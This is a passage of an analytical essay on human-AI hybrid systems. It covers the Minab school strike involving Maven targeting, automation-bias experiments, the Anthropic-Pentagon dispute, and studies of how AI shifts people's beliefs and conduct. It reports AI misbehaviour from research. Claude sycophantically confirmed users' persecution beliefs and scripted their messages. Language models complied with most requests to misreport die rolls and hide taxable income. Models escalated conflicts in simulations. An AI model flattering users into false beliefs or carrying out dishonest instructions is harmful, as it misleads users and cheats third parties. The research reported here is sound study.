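Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave the Los Angeles Times a fuller account in September. They said the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault in late February, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff entered the school site into Maven with its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

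The Pentagon also had specialists in preventing civilian harm, a group the Biden administration expanded after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. They map the civilians around a target, estimate how many will be present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. None of the remaining specialists reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine without being compulsory. Nobody knows whether a review would have saved the school.

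In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target of the Minab school strike, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes a White House spokeswoman replying that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

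The investigators' account comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its report. In October, Pentagon leaders planned to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to release it. The Pentagon had not named the causes by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays reporting from The Atlantic.

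### Error, divergence or a preference for speed?

The simplest reading is that the strike was an error. A database entry was out of date, nobody wanted to hit a school, and the United States gained nothing from it. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". The entry would have been wrong without Maven. On this reading, the error resembles the wrong public holiday date in the care-home software, with far worse consequences.

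But people had noticed the changes in Minab, whereas a wrong date is an error that nobody has noticed. The information sat in the wrong system for almost seven years, and the Pentagon had dismissed most of the people whose job was to look for it. That suggests the Pentagon valued speed over checking. It also resembles the selective correction described earlier, in which a company quickly fixes the mistakes that cost it money and leaves the others. Establishing such a pattern would require comparing how quickly the Pentagon corrects errors that delay strikes with how quickly it corrects errors that endanger civilians, and no one has published that comparison.

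Divergence is harder to establish, partly because leaders chose the tempo openly. The administration ordered the assault and Hegseth cut the teams. Nobody chose to kill schoolchildren, but the preference for speed came from these leaders rather than emerging unnoticed from the interaction of officers and software. The Insider's *Neither Pandora’s box nor a panacea* argues that officials determine the effects of military AI through the systems and tasks they choose. Maven made the chosen speed feasible and gave some staff the false impression that something else was doing the checking.

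The evidence therefore best supports the reading that a hurried institution failed to catch an old error. It would look more like divergence if the military kept returning to the same tempo after people tried to slow it down. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies, and one person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. This is a real improvement, but it takes almost no extra time. Centcom also held a symposium on reducing civilian harm in October. Rebuilding the specialist teams and letting them delay strikes would be more revealing. If the number of targets per day then fell, that would show the tempo was a choice leaders could reverse. The case for divergence would be much stronger if officers found ways around the teams and the number stayed the same.

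### Do soldiers defer to AI?

Many critics expect officers to approve whatever the software recommends. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for accepting a machine's recommendation when other available information should have led to doubt. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement, is called "algorithm aversion".

Rejecting a machine's correct output can kill people, as can following a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

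*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest experimental study of serving personnel, found that they were mostly reluctant to follow AI recommendations, especially when a strike would put many civilians at risk. Researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to a reader's summary in the comments under Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants judged strike scenarios with recommendations from either an AI or human analysts, and the second experiment also showed them three pieces of source data. Explanations made participants less reluctant to follow the AI and encouraged them to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully.

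This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust AI, but another commenter wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew they were in an experiment. Reluctance is also hard to judge without knowing how often the AI was right. A soldier who hesitates before a strike that could kill twenty bystanders may be showing good sense. Explanations aren't always a safeguard either. In Minab, an explanation based on the database would have been that the target was a Revolutionary Guard facility, which might have made officers more confident.

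The same commenter pointed to press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from a program called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick approvals were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, an experiment on whether individual operators defer to AI would miss the main problem, because even a careful operator could be following a standard that commanders had set too low.

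Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Both groups were about 22 years old on average and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in testing.

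In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, but whether the adviser was human made little difference to them.

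Kahn and colleagues probably exaggerate both groups' aversion to AI when they report that each rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so we would expect about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would then count as having rejected good advice. Cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so such cases could account for most of the reported rejections. The researchers accept that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

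The results for wrong advice are more solid. They are encouraging because the cadets resisted that advice under time pressure. West Point's training may be the reason, but the experiment can't show this. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and none had yet served as an officer.

These experiments also differ greatly from the reported failure in Minab. The cadets saw a wrong recommendation and could check it, whereas some people at Centcom took the absence of a warning to mean that all was well. Researchers call this an omission error, and Kahn and colleagues say their design could not test for it. They also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A cadet who sees ten aircraft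 has no time to become complacent, unlike an officer whose software has been right for six months.

*Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* reports another experiment, in which participants made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. The results suggest that people sometimes give AI-supplied data little weight. Together, these studies suggest that blind obedience to AI is less common than critics fear. They cannot show what happens when a headquarters removes reviewers because it believes software has taken over their work.

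### A supplier that kept its limits

Customers can also put pressure on safeguards. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but talks over how the military could use Claude broke down early in 2026. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

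In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally applies to firms with links to foreign adversaries. The designation barred military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

The Pentagon argues that it cannot depend on a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may support. Emil Michael, its technology chief, complained that Anthropic ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in other accounts, and they are hard to reconcile with Claude's role in Maven. Still, many people who want tight limits on military AI would agree that elected governments should set them, rather than a private company.

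Anthropic argues that the Pentagon punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety. In August, a federal judge in California agreed and struck down one of two supply chain risk designations. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Anthropic's ability to influence Claude through training and updates, and on Claude's past refusals of government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

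Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the judges had interpreted a law meant for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse the request, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Michael said the company was still a supply chain risk.

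In Mohseni's model, sanctions protect people when they fall on harmful variants. In this case, a powerful buyer penalized a supplier, Anthropic, for keeping a restriction. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, and other companies, including OpenAI, have taken on work it used to do. If they accept fewer limits, the military's mixture of people and software will have lost a constraint even though Anthropic never gave it up.

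But Anthropic survived the loss. It kept its two limits, and in November it raised $81.3 billion in a record stock market listing. A company with enough other customers can survive this kind of pressure, but one that sells only to the military might not. The dispute also offers little evidence about tempo, since no public account suggests that Anthropic wanted officers to spend longer on each target. Its limit on autonomous weapons would keep a person in the decision, but that person could be an officer with five seconds to approve a strike.

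### Could AI make force more discriminate?

The same software could help armies to spare civilians. A program can compare every target with recent satellite images, school registers and maps of hospitals without getting tired. Palantir's new feature does part of this work. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) assesses possible humanitarian benefits as well as problems such as misplaced trust and faulty data. The Vincennes case also suggests that a frightened crew may sometimes do better to rely on the machine.

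Whether this happens depends largely on what armies do with the time they save. Our 20 reviewers have 14,400 minutes between them each day. Suppose that preparing a target takes them 60 minutes and reviewing it takes 15, so they can handle 192 targets a day. New software cuts the preparation to 3 minutes. If they stay at 192 targets, they can spend 72 minutes reviewing each one. If they keep to 15-minute reviews, they can handle 800. If their commander wants 1,000, each review falls to 11.4 minutes, which is less than before the software.

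Even if software identified every target correctly, civilian deaths could still rise. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) points out that decision-support systems also increase the number of lawful targets an army can find and attack. If better software halves the civilian deaths per strike but the army carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. But a faster campaign might also end a war sooner. Anyone making either claim about Iran would need a reliable count of civilian deaths and some estimate of how a slower war would have gone.

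### Arms control

A country that slows down alone may lose, so the obvious remedy is an agreement to slow down together. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, draw on the history of nuclear treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits because the limits made both safer. They review proposals to ban weapons that operate independently of people, to agree on degrees of autonomy, and to make countries more open about the systems they build. They also cite simulations in which five older language models, acting as national decision-makers, tended to escalate conflicts. This is a reason for both sides to keep people in charge of such decisions.

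The main difficulty with an AI treaty is verification. One nuclear treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, but they would have nothing comparable to measure in AI. Developers can also copy or change AI quickly, and private companies lead its development, so a treaty might be out of date before countries signed it.

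Fujimoto and Benz therefore think confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits, are more promising in the near term. Some modest steps already exist. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. A United Nations expert group has drafted similar language on autonomous weapons. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaningful Human Command* that the group's wording has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

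Hepworth and colleagues want to go further and replace control with command. A commander would set the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and machines would carry out the details, much as junior officers do now. This may be more realistic than asking a person to supervise hundreds of fast decisions. But if a junior officer finds a playground where her orders describe a barracks, she can understand that the commander would want her to stop. Armies would need good evidence that a machine could do the same before they relied on it.

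Either approach would need a way to tell real judgement from a formality. Countries could agree to record how long officers spend on each target, how often they reject a recommendation, and how old the intelligence is. They would be reluctant to show such records to an enemy, and could falsify them if they did. A country could still use the records to inspect its own forces. An inspector could also put an outdated target on the list during an exercise and see whether anyone removed it.

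## How does working with AI change what people believe, value and do?

Most safeguards in a hybrid depend on people who can still recognise a mistake. An inspector who tests officers by adding an outdated target to a list learns something only if an officer can still tell that it is wrong. Similarly, a care-home manager's review of a rota is useful because she compares it with her own idea of a good week for the residents, which did not come from the software. But after two years of approving short shifts, she might come to see them as normal. She would then approve the next rota in good conscience, and head office would record that a person had checked it, even though the company no longer had a standard independent of the software.

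The software could also lead her to believe something false, such as that residents don't notice who helps them dress. Or her beliefs and values might stay the same while she stopped acting on them, because the software had a rota ready and she was too busy to write the one she wanted. Researchers have good evidence that AI can change people's judgements and actions, at least briefly, but they know much less about whether it changes their values.

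### Learning a program's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average mood was more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. On new groups of faces, the program answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

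The program exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If a set of answers had no pattern except that 53% of them were "sad", a program that always answered "sad" would match 53% of them, and no program could do better. Glickman and Sharot trained a program on answers like these, and it classified every group as sad. When they trained a program on accurate answers with the same small bias, its bias stayed small.

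Another 50 people then worked with the program from the main experiment. For each of 300 groups of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the program's and could then change theirs. Before working with the program, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In their first answers for each group, that share rose to 51% in the first round with the program and 61% in the last. They had learned to judge faces more as the program did, and were not copying it, because they gave these answers before seeing the program's. Among people who saw other people's answers instead, the share barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5% on average.

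The program's reputation explains part of the difference. The final figure was 55% when the researchers presented the program as a person, and about the same when they presented people's answers as a program's.

The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots on a screen that were moving right. Working with an accurate program cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A program that overstated the true figure by 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points. Both effects were larger when people worked with only one program for five rounds. Their average error fell by 3.6 points with the accurate program, and their estimates were 5 points too high with the biased one. Good rota software might likewise teach a new manager to spot a dangerous gap in cover.

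People misjudged how much each program had influenced them. They thought the accurate program had affected them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were about equal. A manager may therefore sincerely say that the software has not changed her judgement when it has.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a popular program that makes images from written descriptions. When they prompted it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. People who saw these images became more likely to pick a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not.

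The researchers expect small biases to compound as people's altered judgements become training data for new programs, but their main experiment covered only one pass, from people to a program and back to people. They would need to train a second program on the biased answers to see whether the bias kept growing or levelled off. Outside a laboratory, people may also discover their mistakes. A doctor who picks up a bias from a scanning program may learn from a biopsy that she was wrong, but a care-home manager has no equivalent test for whether residents had enough company.

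### Writing with an assistant

Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft or refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested whether using AI this way can change what writers think. They asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Its suggestions shifted the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

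Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). They ran two experiments with more than 2,500 people, on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice that it was biased. The assistant changed attitudes more than similar arguments shown as plain text did, so writing with it seems to have an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

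Most commercial assistants do not openly push a political opinion. *Reactive Writers* (2026) treats strongly opinionated assistants as an extreme case that makes the process easier to observe, but notes that apparently neutral models also have political and moral leanings. Any assistant also has to suggest some arguments ahead of others. Ordinary assistants probably have a smaller effect than the ones in these experiments, but far more people use them.

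A sycophantic assistant, one that flatters or agrees too readily, can influence people without having an opinion of its own. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. Sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, yet people trusted the AI more and preferred it. In a hybrid, such an assistant could strengthen a manager's existing views. If she thinks a family's complaint is unreasonable, she may feel surer after asking the AI.

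### Situational disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often AI might affect people like this in everyday use. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer. The paper covers situational disempowerment, in which a person in a given situation holds false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not their own, or acts against their values.

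Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the site is scrubland when it is home to endangered species, which would distort her beliefs. It might subtly pressure her into putting economic needs above a forest she cares about, which would distort her value judgement. Or she might still want to protect the forest but submit an AI-drafted public comment that fails to express her view, because she is short of time. This would distort her action, even though her beliefs and values had not changed.

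By this definition, following advice or losing a skill does not necessarily disempower someone. For example, a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars because she has satellite navigation can still go where she wants.

The researchers mainly measured *potential* disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows somebody's deepest values. They looked for conversations in which distortion could easily happen, such as those where a user repeatedly asked Claude to judge right and wrong for her. They counted *actual* disempowerment only when the transcript contained signs of it, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. One Claude model filtered out mostly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a stronger one rated the rest.

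The table combines rates from Anthropic's summary of the research with the paper's figures for actual disempowerment.

| What might be distorted | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

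Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues note that, at the rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. It was around 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

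Conversations with the potential for harm showed signs of actual harm only some of the time. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, and roughly one in ten of these contained signs that the user had adopted such a belief and acted on it. The figure for actions was about one in fifty. Both figures are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The study found no distorted value judgements, but there may have been some, since a person whose values have shifted may not notice.

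These rates also depend on how accurately Claude rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Small errors also matter a great deal because severe cases are rare. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the severe cases in the beliefs row. The researchers did find that some users classified as treating Claude as their master had instead told Claude to call *them* "Master". The researchers present the rates as a broad picture.

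### What people asked for

In the worst conversations about beliefs, users described being watched or followed, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" instead of questioning the story. Users then built on each confirmation, and most of these conversations became more extreme. Claude tended to agree with a false belief the user already had, or to claim certainty about something nobody could know, such as another person's thoughts. It seldom invented the false belief itself.

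When users' actions were distorted, Claude had usually written scripts for them. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions on how long to wait before sending. Some of these users later wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. In conversations about values, users asked whether they had behaved badly or whether a partner was abusive, and usually accepted Claude's judgment.

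Users had mostly asked for this help, so the pattern looks more like people handing over decisions and Claude accepting them than like manipulation. An assistant could reduce the risk by asking users what they want to say before writing it for them. But handing over a decision can be reasonable, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people sometimes defer by choice.

### Do users approve?

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs up. Approval was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. It was well below the overall rate where users seemed to have acted against their values or made a judgement that was not their own. Where users had adopted false beliefs, approval was above the overall rate,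 perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false.

Timing could explain part of the higher approval. The overall approval rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and worrying conversations also became more common over that period. Worrying conversations would therefore tend to have higher approval even if users liked them no more than other conversations from the same month. If they all came from the last five full months, timing alone would add about three percentage points. The researchers checked that the pattern held across topics, but they do not mention checking it by month.

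If users do prefer these conversations, developers who train a model to win approval could make it more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested one version of this with a standard preference model (also called a reward model). They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each and kept the one the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the preference model neither made the problem much worse nor corrected it.

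The line between help and disempowerment is also debatable. In one test conversation, a tired user who had not eaten and had a report due asked the AI to "just decide for me". The preference model favoured an answer that told her to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The researchers classified this answer as supporting disempowerment, and preferred one that gave much the same advice but left the choice to her. Many people would find the first answer more helpful. Whether approval settles such a case depends on values as much as evidence.

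### A rise without a known cause

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May, but the rate kept climbing for several months instead of jumping when they came out, so they probably do not explain the whole increase.

Users also rated more conversations about personal subjects over the year, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the rate rose within those subjects too. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Fewer people may also have rated Claude's coding mistakes as it got better at coding, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The rise is worth investigating, but it does not show that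 Claude's behaviour or its users' values changed.

### Delegating dishonesty

AI can also change what a hybrid does without changing anybody's mind. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test in which people see a die roll and earn as many cents as the number they report. 597 Americans each reported ten rolls, either themselves or through a simple program.

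| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported each number themselves | 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the three program groups could choose to delegate or report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

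The likely explanation is that vague instructions make cheating more comfortable. People have to spell out the lie when they tell a program to report a six when the die shows a two, but turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the details to the program. But the dial probably exaggerates the difference, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. Someone who chose at random would have had a six in seven chance of being counted as a cheat.

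Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask the AI for significantly more of it. But the AI models complied more often than the human agents did. When told to report a six every time, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79%. In a similar experiment, participants could hide income from a tax that went to the Red Cross, and the AI models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two experiments, even though refusing cost them money.

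Delegation can therefore increase cheating even if nobody asks for more of it. Of the 390 instructions written for AI, 55 asked for a six every time. An AI that complied 98% of the time would carry out 54 of them, while people who complied 40% of the time would carry out 22. Human reluctance prevented much of the cheating, and it might also lead care home managers to delay harmful cuts. The study is only partial evidence for this, because its human agents were strangers doing a small online task, with no boss who could dismiss them.

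The researchers tried three messages to discourage the AI from cheating. One was a general reminder about honesty, another explained that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third prohibited it outright. They put each message either in the developer's standing instructions to the model or at the end of the user's request. The prohibition worked best when placed at the end of the request, but it is also the hardest to use widely, because somebody has to anticipate each kind of cheating and write a rule against it. GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the six versions, but in the die-roll task the three newer models still cheated more often than not with every version except the prohibition at the end of the request.

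All four models are now old, so current models may behave better. Another safeguard is to let people keep doing the task themselves. After trying it both ways, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do so in future.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more public-spirited behaviour when people delegated to artificial agents in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Deciding in advance may have helped, because an agent keeps to its strategy where a person might lose their nerve partway through. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people chose human agents who would give away the least money on their behalf, so people also use human agents to avoid uncomfortable choices.

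### Do the changes last?

None of these experiments can show that AI changes people's values permanently. Sharma and colleagues define values as principles that guide a person across many situations, and a die game tests behaviour in only one. Someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" to earn a few cents may still return a lost wallet. In the face and writing experiments, the researchers measured judgements or opinions during the session or just after it, and these might have returned to normal within a day. Similarly, the researchers who studied the Claude transcripts examined single conversations and did not follow users over time.

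Longer trials have mostly measured whether AI makes people feel better. One found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but that it did not improve their well-being (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). People can follow advice for a few weeks without their values changing.

To detect a lasting change, researchers would need to record people's values before they start using an assistant, decide at random who gets one, and test everyone months later without it. The tests should include kinds of situations where nobody had asked the AI for help. Researchers would also need a comparison with human influence, because a manager may change as much after two years under a boss obsessed with costs as after two years of approving an AI's rotas.

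### Could distorted teams win?

Sharma and colleagues connect individual disempowerment to Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument. People will probably have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI working alone. If these teams' work consistently expresses different values from the work of people without AI, and the teams win because they are faster or more capable, a growing share of important work will express values that the people doing it do not hold. This could happen even if a person on every team approves the final result.

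The argument depends on several links that nobody has tested together. The first is that the distortion must push many teams in the same direction. If one assistant makes reports too harsh and another makes them too lenient, the errors may cancel out. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that AI help makes people's writing and ideas more alike, and this would make a common direction more likely. But people's work can become more alike without their values becoming misaligned. Sharma and colleagues also found the most disempowerment potential in people's private lives and very little in software development, which suggests caution about applying the argument to paid work.

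The distorted teams also have to outperform teams that use AI more carefully. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI tend to outperform people alone, but that doesn't show how these two kinds of team compare. Suppose three inspectors write reports on care homes for local councils. The first works alone and finishes four a week. The second edits AI drafts that are too forgiving about understaffed shifts, so her reports are lenient, and she finishes ten. The third decides on her verdict before she opens the program, uses it for the rest, and finishes eight. The second finishes six more reports a week than the first but only two more than the third, so most of her lead over the first comes from using AI at all.

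Finally, customers have to tolerate the distortion. If councils refused to pay for one report in five for being too lenient, the second inspector would be paid for eight a week and lose her advantage over the third. Councils could do this only if their staff still recognized lenient reports, which would be harder if the staff had learned what a good report looks like from the same program.

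## Would connecting brains to machines keep the goals human?

People who fear losing a competition with AI could try to join it instead, which supporters call "the merge". In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argued that this had already started, because phones and social media feeds shape what people do, and people then improve the software behind them. He thought that two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict, so forming a single team was "probably our best-case scenario". He used the term broadly, to include both electrodes in the brain and a very close friendship with a chatbot.

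Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has a similar aim. Mint's *From Musk to Meta* reports that he wants to make more implants so that people can keep pace with superintelligent AI that might go wrong. The technology entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix went further at the TED conference in April 2026. According to *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026), he compared merging with AI to the union of two cells that gave rise to complex life, and warned that AI will be "a replacement" and not a tool if people stay separate from it.

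The argument is that connecting brains to machines would keep people both safe and relevant, but it could do one without the other. An employee can stay useful to a ruthless company by adopting its aims. Similarly, people with implants might keep their place in the economy while their work had less and less to do with what they used to want.

Some supporters add that no other arrangement could last. They argue that open conflict ends when one side wins, and that strict human control fails because companies that give their AI more freedom overtake the rest. People would not keep an AI sealed off from the world because it would not be useful enough. If AI governs alone, people cannot protect themselves. That leaves a joint organism in which neither part can work without the other. Pugnet (2026), in *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, similarly holds that controlling AI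 from outside may work for a few years, but only integration will last.

Even if every alternative is unstable, the joint organism might be unstable too. Suppose AI systems could move money only with several people's approval. A country that dropped this requirement would move faster, and the others would have to follow it or fall behind. Phoenix's comparison with cells is also less comforting than it sounds because, as Mohseni noted, mitochondria no longer control most of their own genes. Supporters of the merge need a reason to think that people would not lose control as mitochondria did.

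### What interfaces can do in late 2026

A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer and reads the brain's signals or stimulates it. The best-known implants read intended movement. When a paralysed person tries to move her hand, cells in her motor cortex still fire, and software can learn which patterns go with which movements. Noland Arbaugh, who received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024, can move a cursor this way. The implant only sends his intentions to a computer. It does not give him AI "fused right into his brain", a prospect Vance describes in *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story.

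On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that American regulators had approved a larger trial for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that more than 30 people had taken part in its earlier studies. Neuralink still cannot sell the device, and unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) reports that regulators could take 12 to 18 months to review a sales application. Reliability is also a concern, because some of the electrode threads pulled back within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, leaving fewer that worked. Neuralink reported that his performance improved after it changed how the software processed the signals.

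China approved a brain implant called NEO for sale in March 2026. It is the world's first invasive brain interface for movement that doctors can use routinely outside a trial, according to *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (Dhawan, 2026). NEO sits on the membrane around the brain and uses eight sensors to control an air-powered glove, which gives people with spinal injuries some use of a hand.

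Other implants read attempted speech. Card and colleagues reported in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024) that one let a man with ALS talk through a computer with about 97% of the words correct. A year later, in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The researcher Anna Wexler still considers alarm about mind-reading premature. In a Politico article reproduced by SoylentNews (2026), she says neural data can't yet reveal private thoughts, and that anything it does reveal can be learned in other ways. She is broadly right about the devices people can buy, but Kunz and colleagues took the risk seriously enough to test a safeguard, in which the implant ignored inner speech until the user thought of a password.

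Companies and laboratories have much bigger plans. In January 2026, OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, a brain-interface startup that Altman helped to found. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) treats the deal as evidence that his prediction is also a pitch to investors. His argument could still be right, but his financial interest is a reason to look for support from people without one. MIT Media Lab's *Merging Brain and AI at the Nanoscale* describes tiny devices that might one day act as extra, electronic neurons, though this is long-term speculation. The gains for healthy people are small so far. The ethicist Marcello Ienca told Mint that stimulation through a headset can slightly improve concentration and memory.

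### A copilot that guesses the target

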